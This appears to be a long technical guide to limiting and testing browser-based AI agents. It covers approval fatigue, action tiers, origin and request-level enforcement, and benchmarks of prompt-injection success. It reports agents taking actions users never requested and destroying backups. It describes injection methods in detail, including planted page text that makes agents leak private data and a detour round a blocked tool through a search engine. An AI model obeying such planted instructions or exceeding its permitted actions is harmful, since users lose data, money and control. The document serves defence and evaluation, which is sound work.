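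By contrast, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in October that most Claude apps would by default stop asking users on its Pro, Max and Team plans to approve each action. Instead, an automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones, and Claude then tries another approach. The announcement does not mention Anthropic's Chrome extension by name. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

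### Approval by habit

Anthropic made the change because Claude Code users accept 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

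Anthropic was defending a product decision, and the testers' own files were not at risk. A shell command is also harder to judge than a request to spend $31.43 on eggs. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so people do not approve everything without thinking.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied more ordinary decisions. People who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide whether to approve each action approved 40.3% of these. About a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass, and a similar share approved permanently deleting an old timesheet.

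Participants may have wanted some of the actions they approved. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, for example, which many travellers would welcome. Asking for confirmation still stopped about 60% of the unrequested actions, while participants approved 94% of the required ones.

Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. They therefore blocked fewer unrequested actions than the group that had to review every action. The groups differed in several ways, so Yan does not attribute the gap to any one feature. A "never" rule at least prevents hurried approvals, because it blocks the action without asking the user.

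Smaller studies suggest why people stop reading approval requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do.

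Asking about every action can therefore be less safe than asking only about a few important ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this by treating a person's attention as limited. Each harmless request uses up some of it, so little may be left when a dangerous one arrives.

The content of a request matters as well. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information someone needs to judge an action may lie outside it. "Pay £480 to this supplier?" looks reasonable unless the clerk can see that the firm paid the same invoice on Tuesday. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests requests should also show whether the user can recover from the action. It warns against treating past approvals as a preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

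An automated reviewer spares users the fatigue of approving actions themselves, but it also takes the decision away from them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only user approval or automated review, and that users may have little or no control over the reviewer. Limiting what the agent can do eases the problem, because code then refuses most unwanted actions without involving a person or a second model.

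### Sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them

The few actions worth asking about are mostly those that are hard to undo. The table gives a rough order.

| How hard it is to undo | Examples | Sensible control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to undo | Scrolling, turning a page of results | Let the agent proceed |
| The user can undo it alone in a few minutes | Saving a draft, filling a shopping basket, moving an email to the bin | Let the agent proceed and keep a record |
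| Undoing it takes someone else's help or costs money | Submitting an expense claim, placing an order, booking a hotel | Ask the user first |
| Nobody can reliably undo it | Sending a message, permanently deleting a file, transferring money | Let the user take the final step |

Actions described by the same word can belong in different rows. Deleting an email usually moves it to the bin, while deleting an account may erase everything in it. Removing a label from one email is easy to undo, but after a bulk removal, as in OpenAI's tests of Operator, the user may not remember which messages had it. A permission granted to another company is easy to withdraw, but the company keeps whatever it has already copied.

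The damage an agent's mistake does can depend heavily on the system it is working in. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small models risky tasks on nine database systems. Apache Cassandra automatically saves a copy before it empties or deletes a table, and none of its 432 trials ended in the permanent loss of protected data, compared with 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite.

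The comparison is imperfect. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy, and the test set-up prevented MySQL's change log from restoring the data. The choice of model also mattered about as much as the choice of database. Still, Kaya and colleagues give a developer good reason to test the undo function before letting an agent use a website. Someone should make a harmless change, reverse it and check that everything is back as it was. The agent should have no access to the backups.

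### The expense form and the payment

A draft in the firm's expense system belongs in the table's second row, so the agent does not need to ask permission to type or save. For each invoice, it takes five actions, filling in four fields and clicking the save button. If it asked about each action, the clerk would reach the fiftieth request on the tenth invoice. After that many requests, Anthropic's testers were refusing only about 5% of dangerous commands.

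Code should do the checking instead. Before the agent starts, code searches the existing drafts and claims for the invoice number to avoid duplicates. Before the agent clicks, code uses versioned references and confirms that the button is still labelled "Save draft", since "Submit" may be right beside it. After the save, code reloads the draft and compares the four fields with the original values. This would catch a false "Saved" message or an amount entered as £48 instead of £480. The clerk then reads the draft once before submitting it.

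The payment belongs in the last row. A British bank transfer often arrives within seconds, and the bank may be unable to get it back. The agent can choose the supplier from the list of saved payees and enter the amount and invoice number, but the clerk should press the button that sends the payment, and ideally the agent has no permission to press it.

The clerk should see three details beside the button: the payee, the amount and any earlier payment for the same invoice. Code should take these from the bank's page and the firm's records, because an agent's own report can be wrong, as Operator's was when it reported $19.68 for a $31.43 purchase.

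If the bank's page freezes after the clerk presses the button, neither the clerk nor the agent should try again until the account's transaction list shows whether the money has gone. A second payment of £480 would go to a genuine supplier, who would probably return it, but the firm might wait weeks for the refund.

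## Where to enforce the limits

The clerk's agent may save an expense claim as a draft but must never submit it. A developer could write that rule into the model's instructions, leave out a tool, block a button on the page, restrict the agent to certain origins, or block the request the browser sends to submit a claim.

| Place | What a limit there can express | What it misses | Who maintains it |
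|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | Anything a person can put into words | The model may misread the rule, reason its way round it or obey an injection instead | The developer, sometimes the user |
| The tool list | Which kinds of operation the agent has at all | What a permitted click will do | The developer |
| The page element | Which buttons and fields the agent may use | Wrong or missing labels, and redesigned pages | The developer, site by site |
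| The origin | Which sites the agent may read and which it may act on | Differences between actions on the same site | The browser's maker, an administrator, or a model that picks sites for each task |
| The network request | Which changes may reach a site, with amounts and counts | Harmful content inside a permitted request | Whoever maps the site's requests, ideally its owner |

### Instructions and tool lists

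Instructions can cover cases that nobody could list beforehand, such as "stop if anything about this invoice looks odd", but they don't guarantee that the agent will comply. BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, warns its model about prompt injection. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* tested the agent with GPT-5.4 and found that it still typed private data into an attacker's form in 81% to 100% of runs, depending on the kind of data.

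Leaving out a tool is a firmer limit, but another tool may do the same job. Meng and colleagues examined an attack on Operator in which a public GitHub page contained instructions to copy the user's private email address from Hacker News, a discussion site, and send it to the attacker. Stopping the navigation tool from opening Hacker News may not prevent this. In preliminary experiments with an open-source agent, the researchers found that the agent could reach the same logged-in page by searching for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicking on the result.

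Removing the navigation tool would fail in the same way if the agent can still click its way to a search engine or a page with the right link. The developer has to remove clicking as well, or check where the browser is going no matter how the agent got there.

### Why a click has no fixed meaning

An agent that works with an email service directly may have a "send email" tool that takes the recipient, subject and text as arguments. Code can check all three before the email is sent. A browser agent's call contains only "click element 101", and *Prismata* points out that this click could complete a purchase or reply to someone's review.

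An attacker can exploit this by changing the page rather than the agent's plan. In branch steering, the agent takes a step that would be valid on a legitimate page, such as accepting a cookie notice, but the attacker has created the notice, and its button does something else. A rule about the click tool cannot catch this because the agent has used the tool as the developer intended.

### Testing keyword blocking on difficult buttons

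Vardanyan tries to infer what a click will do from the button's label. Code that the model cannot override blocks clicks on elements whose labels contain words such as "refund", "delete", "transfer" or "password" unless the user confirms. Because the rule depends on labels, it gives little protection when an agent clicks on coordinates in a screenshot.

Vardanyan does not report how many dangerous buttons the rule catches. The table shows how the rule would treat some invented examples if the code searches for those four words anywhere in the label.

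| Button | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete customer" | Deletes a record | Blocked |
| "Continue", on the last page of a checkout | Places an order | Allowed |
| "Remove" | Deletes a record | Allowed |
| "Löschen", German for "delete" | Deletes a record | Allowed |
| A bin icon with no label | Deletes a record | Allowed |
| A bin icon labelled "Delete" for screen readers | Deletes a record | Blocked |
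| "Airport transfers" | Opens a travel page | Blocked, though harmless |

The developer will need to add synonyms and translations for every language the agent might encounter. Longer lists cause more false alarms. A rule against "post", which Vardanyan suggests for research agents, would also block a "Find postcode" button on a British address form if the code matches parts of words.

No list of words can catch the unlabelled icon or the misleading "Continue" button. The code could refuse to click any button without a label, but the agent would then get stuck on forms with unlabelled date pickers.

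On a site the agent uses often, it is better to list the permitted buttons and refuse all others. A mislabelled or translated button then stays blocked until someone has checked what it does. Keyword blocking is a reasonable and easy extra safeguard on unfamiliar sites, where nobody has written such a list.

### Chrome's origin limits

The browser determines a page's origin from its address, so a misleading button cannot disguise it. Chrome relies on this in a design called Agent Origin Sets, which sorts the origins a task needs into read-only and read-writable ones.

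Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping basket on another. The recipe site could be read-only and the shop read-writable. An injection in the recipe might add something strange to the basket, but it could not make the agent click anything in the user's email, because the email site would be neither read-only nor read-writable. The planning model, which decides the agent's next step, can also use pages the user has chosen to share.

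Origins are a coarse unit, though. Meng and colleagues object that Chrome offers only two settings, reading and full interaction. An origin limit that lets an agent put eggs in an Amazon basket also lets it buy them. One origin can also contain pages by different people. For example, a user's private Google document and a stranger's Google form are both at docs.google.com.

Chrome's second check, the User Alignment Critic, can make finer distinctions. This separate model vets each action, and when it rejects one, it returns a reason so that the planning model can try something else. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user. The critic receives only a description of the action. If that description mentions only a click on "Continue", the critic may be unable to detect that the click will place an order. Google's accounts of the critic give no figures for how often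 it misses a harmful action or rejects a useful one.

### Has Chrome added the read-only set?

Google's first release tracked only the read-writable set. The agent, called auto browse, launched on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In April, Bawa wrote in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (2026) that the team was tuning the agent's defences based on real use. In August, Berschadski wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* (2026) that Chrome limits the agent to origins strictly relevant to its task.

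Neither of them mentions the read-only set, so it is unclear whether Chrome now tracks it. That set would keep unrelated frames and advertisements away from the model. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini in early 2026, it read frames from other sites. That would be expected without a read-only set, but the full design would also allow Chrome to read a frame relevant to the task.

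Origin limits are also harder to enforce from outside the browser. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026) examined Android agents that read web pages through the phone's accessibility service. The fields the researchers inspected did not show the origin of each piece of text, so such an agent may receive an advertisement and the page around it with nothing to tell them apart.

### SOPBench and SOPGuard

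*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, published in June 2026, tested how often agents move private data from one origin to another. Its benchmark, SOPBench, uses mostly imitation websites. Ten kinds of site contain private data, such as bank, email and pharmacy accounts, and five are sites where the data could leak, such as Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, the user asks the agent to do a task on a page with private data and then an ordinary task on a second page, where an attacker has planted instructions. The researchers counted a run as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

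ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked private data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92 of 150. For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from 3% for personnel records leaking to Reddit to 100% for most kinds of data leaking to Google Forms. These tests favored the attacker, because the private data was already in the agent's history and the attacker had planted text requesting the specific details that the agent had just handled. A real attacker would often have to guess which details to request, and newer models would probably resist more often.

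BrowserOS also copied data from one site to another without an attack. It did this in every run where the user asked it to write a summary of a page into a text box on that page, and the page contained a frame with private data from another site. It never copied the data when it visited the two pages one after the other with no planted text.

The researchers then built SOPGuard, which adds an origin check to BrowserOS:

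1. When the agent reads a page, the software stores the text with a label for the page's origin.
2. When the agent writes something new, the software asks the model which stored items it used. An average of three bank balances, for example, inherits the bank's label.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, code compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, the software pauses and shows the user both origins. The agent types the text only if the user approves.

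SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to 0.00 in both the attack and the no-attack tests. It made tasks 2.07% to 5.79% slower, and the researchers detected no significant loss of task success. A transfer that the user approves does not count as a violation, so the zero rate shows that SOPGuard caught the transfers but doesn't measure how many users would approve them by habit.

The second step is the weakest because it relies on a model. GPT-5.4 and the older OpenAI o3 traced origins well, averaging at least 0.955 out of 1 on text from up to ten sites. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did worse. When the researchers wrote injections to disrupt the model's tracking of where the data came from, the violation rate rose only slightly, though they concede a stronger attack may exist.

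Trail of Bits' proposed rule avoids this weakness by treating every origin in the chat as a possible source. SOPBench tried a similar approach to labelling and found it very inaccurate. This approach would flag a reply on Reddit just because the user had checked a bank balance earlier.

They also tested five programs that try to detect injected text. One, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages on each type of site, but it flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones. None of the five could have helped with the frame, since it contained no injected text.

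SOPGuard does not prevent harm within a single site, such as an unwanted purchase. A developer would need a separate check on the addresses the agent opens.

### Checking each request with CELLMATE

A click can mean anything, but an order has to reach the shop somehow. Meng and colleagues therefore check the request that the browser sends. Their system, CELLMATE, is a Chrome extension that works with any browser agent:

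1. The website's owner publishes an "agent sitemap", a file that names every request with security consequences. On Amazon, a GET request for the basket page is "ViewCart", and a POST request to a certain checkout address is "PlaceOrder". The owner, or someone else the user trusts, also writes rules that allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition.
2. A model receives the user's task and predicts which sites it requires. For each site, the model then selects the smallest set of rules that would let the agent finish, and fills in any amounts. It receives no web pages at this stage, so a page cannot influence the choice.
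3. A dialog shows the user the selected rules and amounts. The user can change them before approving.
4. While the agent works, the extension compares each request with the approved rules and blocks whatever they do not permit. The rules stay the same until the user changes them.

The agent can no longer reach Hacker News through a search engine, because the extension blocks the request whether it comes from the navigation tool or a click. With the right rules selected, CELLMATE would also have blocked Operator's egg order.

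The second step can go wrong. On 149 shopping tasks, three models chose the right rules 96.6% to 99.3% of the time. One model, told to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a wishlist, selected a rule about the shopping basket because that rule had a price limit. On the 32 tasks that needed a value such as an amount, each model got both the rules and the values right in 26 to 31 cases. The user can correct such an error in the dialog, but only if they notice it.

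### A $50 limit, and two orders of $49

Suppose a user asks the agent to view an Amazon basket and place the order if the total is under $50. The model selects permission to view the basket and conditional permission to order, with a maximum of $50. When the browser is about to send the "PlaceOrder" request, the extension checks the total. If it is $62, the extension blocks the request before it reaches Amazon.

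The request doesn't include the total, and the checkout page disappears before the request goes out, so the extension has to read the total from that page and remember it. In the researchers' example, the extension reads the fourth line of the order summary. If Amazon added a line for a discount, the extension might read the wrong figure. Meng and colleagues recommend that sites give the total a permanent hidden name so that the extension can find it.

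Timing can cause another error. If the agent changes the quantity from one to two and orders immediately, the extension might check the old total. Amazon prevents this by disabling its checkout button until the new total appears. For other sites, the researchers slow the agent down so that each action takes effect before the next begins.

Even when the order total is accurate, a limit on each order doesn't cap overall spending. Under a $50 limit, an agent could place two $49 orders and spend $98. CELLMATE can prevent this by counting matching requests, so that the rule becomes "one order of up to $50". The extension stores the count in the browser and blocks the second order.

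That rule still permits one order for the wrong item at $49. Turning a sentence into a rule can also change its meaning slightly. Here, the user said "under $50", but the rule allows exactly $50.

### CELLMATE's results and limits

The attacks in WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection against web agents, have become too weak to test a defence properly. When Meng and colleagues repeated them, fewer than 17% succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7% against the other models. The researchers therefore wrote scripts that did what a completely hijacked agent would do.

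The legitimate tasks were to comment on a GitLab issue and to upvote one. The scripts attempted all 12 of WASP's attacker goals on GitLab, such as deleting a project, stealing an access token and adding the attacker as a collaborator. CELLMATE blocked all 12. This is good evidence that the blocking works when the rules are right, regardless of how well the model resists injections. But the test covered one site and two simple tasks, and the researchers did not measure how many everyday tasks an agent could still finish.

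The evaluation of CELLMATE also left out WASP's attacks on a Reddit-style site, where the attacker mostly wants the agent to post phishing or harassment. Posting a comment is a permitted action there, and CELLMATE does not check what the comment says. For the same reason, it could let an agent paste a password into a GitLab comment if the task required permission to comment.

The extension added little delay. Eleven page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a map of 100 requests (7.25% more) and 16.02 seconds with 300 (15% more). In practice, an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. But someone has to write the map. The researchers wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab actions, and a redesign of the site could make parts of it obsolete.

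If a map omits a dangerous request or describes it wrongly, the user has only the protection the browser offered before. CELLMATE also cannot yet check WebSockets, connections that many sites keep open for live updates, because their messages often use formats private to the site. It refuses vague tasks, granting no permissions for "Purchase a coffee maker" because the task doesn't name a shop.

### Pages that mix buttons with strangers' text

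Few sites have a map of their requests. *Prismata*, published in July 2026, describes a defence that doesn't need one. The defence has to deal with text from an attacker that may be on the page, because a model must read part of the page to decide whether a button belongs to the user's task.

*Prismata* relies on the nested structure of web pages, where a button sits inside a container, which sits inside a larger one, and so on up to the whole page. For each button, a model receives only the user's task, the button's own text and this chain of containers. The chain for "Reset password" passes through the account menu. Eve's review is elsewhere on the page, so the model can decide that a password reset is irrelevant to buying a bow without reading the review. The software then disables the button for the agent.

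Other buttons are inside strangers' content, such as the reply button under a review. For these, a model examines the chain of containers from the outside in, one level at a time. When it reaches a container called "Reviews", the software marks everything inside as users' content before the model reads any of it. The software can then hide that content or make it read-only. Alice's agent needs the reviews to find the best bow, so it can read them but not reply. If the two checks give different results for an element, the stricter one applies.

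The method is vulnerable when untrusted content lies on the chain to a button and no heading or similar clue comes before it. The researchers looked at 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on 5,664 saved pages. Only 1,086 (1.2%) contained anything an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no such clue. The vulnerability therefore seems rare, though the counts are approximate because language models did the labelling.

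In tests with three kinds of malicious pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it, a drop of about one ninth. Under attack, it completed 23.0% with Prismata and 4.5% without it. The agent used GPT-5.4 mini and failed most tasks even without the defence, so these results are weak evidence of how many tasks a stronger agent would lose.

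This labelling takes extra model calls. On a set of 20 tasks, charges rose from about $1.11 to $1.62, even though the system reused saved labels for parts of pages it had already processed. The time spent on model requests rose from about 1,650 seconds to 4,130, though some requests can run at the same time.

Prismata should cope better than keyword blocking with a German "Löschen" button or an unlabelled bin icon, because the model also receives the names that the site's developers gave to the surrounding containers. On 20 pages labelled by a human expert, GPT-5.4 nano rarely permitted elements the expert would have blocked, but it blocked about 17% of those the expert would have permitted. Prismata currently works on page text, not screenshots. It also doesn't stop fake reviews from leading Alice's agent to a bad bow, since reading reviews is part of the task.

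### Who vouches for a site's own labels

CELLMATE's map is one example of a site declaring what agents can do there. A simpler version is a permission manifest, a file listing what the site allows agents to do, much as robots.txt lists pages that search engines should not crawl. A site can also use WebMCP to register tools that an agent can call directly. For example, a shop could register a "search products" tool so that the agent would not have to find the search box.

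In each case, the assurance about a site comes from its own owner. Meng and colleagues consider this reasonable for a map of requests, because the owner knows what each request does and wants to protect its customers. Eve can write a review on the shop's page but cannot edit the shop's map. The argument doesn't apply to a site that Eve owns, or to one whose owner forgets that an "export" request also emails the file to someone.

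A manifest may also serve the site's interests more than the user's. For example, a shop might allow agents to buy products but not to compare prices. A manifest also limits an agent only if the agent's software enforces it.

A read-only label on a WebMCP tool is the site's own claim, just as an MCP label is the supplier's. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* describes a defence, WebMCP-Phalanx, that uses cryptographic credentials to tie each tool to whoever registered it. This should prevent an advertisement from passing off its tool as the shop's, but the credential doesn't prove that a tool is harmless.

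The browser could partly test a read-only label by blocking every POST request while the tool runs, but this would miss a tool that changes something through a GET request. Otherwise the user has to rely on someone independent to check the label, such as a company's administrator or a group that maintains a public list. Meng and colleagues compare such a list to EasyList, the volunteer-maintained list behind many ad blockers.

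They doubt that many sites will soon offer tools for agents, noting that most sites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. Their own map also depends on site owners, although a company can write one for the few systems its staff use.

### Limits for the expense form

The clerk's firm uses one expense system, so its administrator can combine several limits. The agent gets no tool for opening addresses, uploading files or running code, and it may contact only the expense system's origin. Code restricts it to four fields and one button on the page.

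The request limit matters most here. The administrator saves a draft and submits a test claim while recording what the browser sends, then allows the request that saves a draft and blocks the one that submits a claim. If the supplier of the expense system later moves the buttons, translates them or replaces them with icons, the agent still cannot submit a claim.

The two requests may go to the same address and differ only in a field set to "draft" or "submitted". If so, the rule has to check that field, and someone should repeat the test after each update. The rule can also check the supplier, invoice number and amount, and refuse a second draft for the same invoice.

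A bank is less likely to supply a map, and the firm should be wary of experimenting with real payments to make one. The agent doesn't need permission to send the payment request anyway, because the clerk presses that button. But an extension that checks requests may not be able to tell whether the clerk or the agent clicked, so the software has to pause the agent when the clerk takes over the tab and lift the block for a single payment.

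## Measuring the risk and the lost usefulness of each tier

The administrator of the clerk's firm can write limits for the expense form, but still has to find out whether they work and how much useful work they prevent. Both answers depend on the model, the sites and the tasks. The most direct test is to run the same agent at each tier, with the same tasks and the same attacks.

### Running the same tasks at every tier

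A small firm could run the test like this:

1. Choose about 50 tasks from real use, such as old invoices. For each task, write down the correct answer and every change the agent should make to a site's records.
2. Set up copies of the sites with test accounts. Put an invented secret in each private area, for example a bank account number that appears nowhere else.
3. Build one version of the agent for each tier. All versions should use the same model and the same instructions, and differ only in their tools and the limits that code enforces.
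4. Save a copy of each site's records, run the task, save a second copy and list the differences. Then restore the first copy before the next run.
5. Run every task on clean pages and again with an attack on one of the pages. Repeat each run several times, because models behave differently from one run to the next.

For each run, the tester records three results separately, along with whether the agent finished the task.

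| Result | How to detect it | Example from the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| The model was misled | It repeats a planted falsehood or tries to do what the attacker wants, even if code stops it | The summary gives the attacker's account number |
| Data left | A planted secret reaches a server that should not have it | The price check opens an address containing the firm's account number |
| An account changed | The site's records differ from the expected changes | The expense system contains a submitted claim as well as a draft |

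A single attack success rate would not separate how often an injection misleads the model from how often data leaves as a result. Suppose an injection requests the firm's bank details and misleads the model in 10 of 50 runs at every tier. Data might leave in nine of those 10 runs with the general interactive agent, four with the navigation-only agent and none with the read-only assistant. Since the model is misled equally often at each tier, the difference comes from the limits on what the agent can do.

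If the attacks never mislead the model, the test can't show whether the limits work, because the agent never attempts anything they should block. The tester can then replace the model with a script that does whatever the attacker wants, as Meng and colleagues did when they tested CELLMATE on WASP's attacks.

Searching outgoing requests for the planted secrets will miss any that the model has encoded. The tester should therefore log every request and check any sent to a server the task did not need.

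If the firm cannot copy a site's database, the tester can compare the test account's order history, sent messages, security settings and connected apps before and after the agent's session. Some entries, such as the time of the last login, change in every session. The tester can identify these by logging in and doing nothing, and then ignore them. A second comparison the next day may catch delayed effects, such as a scheduled payment.

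Rare failures take many runs to find. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent runs without a failure. To show that it is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000. Running 50 tasks six times gives 300 runs, but they are not independent if they reuse the same 50 pages, so adding new pages is better than adding repeats.

The tester should also count how often the agent asked a person for help and how many minutes that took. An agent that completes every task but asks 12 questions about each one may save no time.

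### Building realistic attack pages

Many older test sets hide a single line of instructions in a short piece of text, which makes the attack easy to find. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, built more realistic pages, using 100,000 anonymised tool results from a commercial browser agent with millions of users as a model. They made the pages in four steps:

1. They took text from real websites and anonymised it.
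2. They wrapped the text in web-page code, using eight styles so that the pages differed in structure.
3. They added distractors to every page. A distractor is a harmless element that resembles an attack.
4. On the malicious pages, they either hid an attack in a part of the page that people don't see, or had a model rewrite the visible text so that the attack fitted the page's subject.

The resulting set has 14,719 samples with 11 types of attack. Zhang and colleagues reserved 3,680 for testing and left the rest for training detectors.

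Without the distractors, a crude filter could score well by flagging anything that looks like a command. The distractors appear on clean pages too, so the test also measures how often a filter blocks a harmless page, which is one way a defence makes an agent less useful.

BrowseSafe's test set measures whether a detector recognises a malicious page, but not whether an agent then leaks data or changes an account. To compare tiers, the tester has to add a task, a test account and an attacker's goal to each page.

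Those goals should suit every tier. If every attack tries to buy something, a read-only assistant will get a perfect score because it cannot buy anything. The set also needs attacks that try to make the agent give a false answer, which can happen at every tier, and attacks that try to leak data in a web address, which matter from the navigation-only tier upwards.

Some attacks contain no instructions addressed to a model. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested lures adapted from scams that target people, such as a survey pop-up that asks for proof of identity. They combined five kinds of lure, including urgency and promised rewards, with four kinds of harm, including unsafe downloads and the disclosure of card numbers.

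They also varied the user's request and background information, since whether an action is appropriate can depend on the task. Giving a name and phone number is reasonable when the user wants to sign up for something, but not when the user only wants to read reviews. A tester can use such pairs to check that a defence doesn't block every form.

Five open-source agents fell for an average of 67.5% of the lures. All five ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the rate is a poor guide to current products. But a filter that looks only for injected commands could miss this kind of attack, so a firm's own test should include it.

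### Attack success rates in 2026

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports the results of attacks on browser agents. Professional testers wrote attacks for 129 scenarios, and each model faced 10 attempts per scenario. Anthropic selected scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack, and code checked whether the attack succeeded. The figures below are for models with extended thinking turned on.

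| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 |

Auto mode checks both the text coming into the model and the actions going out. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always checks at least the incoming text, so the two middle columns describe the models and not what customers use. In this test the safeguards mattered more than the choice of model, but in Anthropic's earlier browser test, older safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

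The zeros in the last column could understate the risk if the attackers did not adapt to the defences. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, says that its browser attacks were made against Opus 4.7 and then reused on newer models. If the July attacks had the same origin, nobody designed them to get past auto mode.

A low attack success rate applies only to the attacker and model tested, as a coding test in the same September card shows. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and 0.3% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 with thinking on. The security company Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the rate rose to 19.47%. The check on incoming text reduced that only to 15.76%. Anthropic considers this attacker to have a large advantage over a real one because it trained on the scenarios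 used in the test. Coding is also a different task from browsing.

The measured risk also depends on the choice of attacks. Gray Swan runs a separate benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute and other partners, based on attacks from public competitions. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5. By September, Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark from 28 scenarios to 37, and the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic had also started to include cases where a filter passes the request to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

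Fable 5.1 did better on the September set. Attacks on it succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Most of the successful attacks came when the agent controlled a computer through its screen, the part of the benchmark closest to browsing, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%. Over the whole set, the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most models from other developers were between 24% and 53%.

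The switch to an older model can make results hard to interpret. In one of the September coding tests, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests that the testers sent to Fable 5.1. A firm that runs its own test should log which model answered each request.

These figures are for older models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Cheaper models also seem to be improving, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), an October report on Claude Haiku 5.5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card for Anthropic's latest models. That card has a section on prompt injection, which is a good starting point for anyone choosing one of those models.

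Customers of other companies have fewer published figures. VentureBeat's mid-2026 comparison of developers' safety documents found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks through connected apps, and Google's documents for Gemini 3 models gave no injection rate. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) placed Comet in the most autonomous group of agents it examined but found no published safety tests specific to Comet's agent, from Perplexity or anyone else. For many products, a customer's own tests may be the only source of figures.

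### From one attack to a hundred

The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attacks, at 1% each, is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The formula works for an agent that encounters 100 unrelated attacks, each on a different page, but not for repeated attempts on the same page. In the July browser test, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, about 40 of the 129 scenarios would have had at least one success in 10 attempts, but only 11 did. About four in ten attempts succeeded in those 11 scenarios, and none succeeded in the other 118.

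An earlier result follows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a computer through its screen. If attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 tries. But after 200 tries, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

An attacker who keeps trying on one page may therefore get nowhere, but one who finds a page that works can expect it to work again on other users of the same agent. A test report should give both the share of attempts and the share of scenarios in which attacks succeed, because the first alone would hide that attacks on a few pages succeed nearly half the time.

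### What removing unneeded tools achieved

None of these tests shows what a narrower set of tools would have prevented. Alhindi's seL4 experiment, from November 2026, comes closer. It ran 249 combinations of a task and an attack three times each. Limiting agents to the functions each task needed cut successful attacks from 358 to 52 out of 747 attempts.

AgentDojo's agents call functions such as "send money" instead of using a browser, so removing that function stops them from making payments. A browser agent can pay with the same click tool it needs for almost every task, so a developer who only removed unneeded browser tools would probably see a much smaller effect.

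Alhindi's design is still a good model for testing tiers. Besides the two versions on seL4, it included a third that ran AgentDojo in the ordinary way, where 52% of attacks succeeded. On seL4 with every function available, 48% succeeded, and Alhindi attributes the small gap to the model's varying behaviour. The drop to 7% therefore came from limiting the functions, not from moving the agent to seL4.

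Blocking accounts for only part of the drop from 358 successful attacks to 52. Of the 358 that succeeded with every function available, the kernel stopped 233 by blocking a function the attack required. Another 90 failed for other reasons, for example because the model did not follow the injection that time. The remaining 35 succeeded again, and 17 other attacks succeeded only with the limited set.

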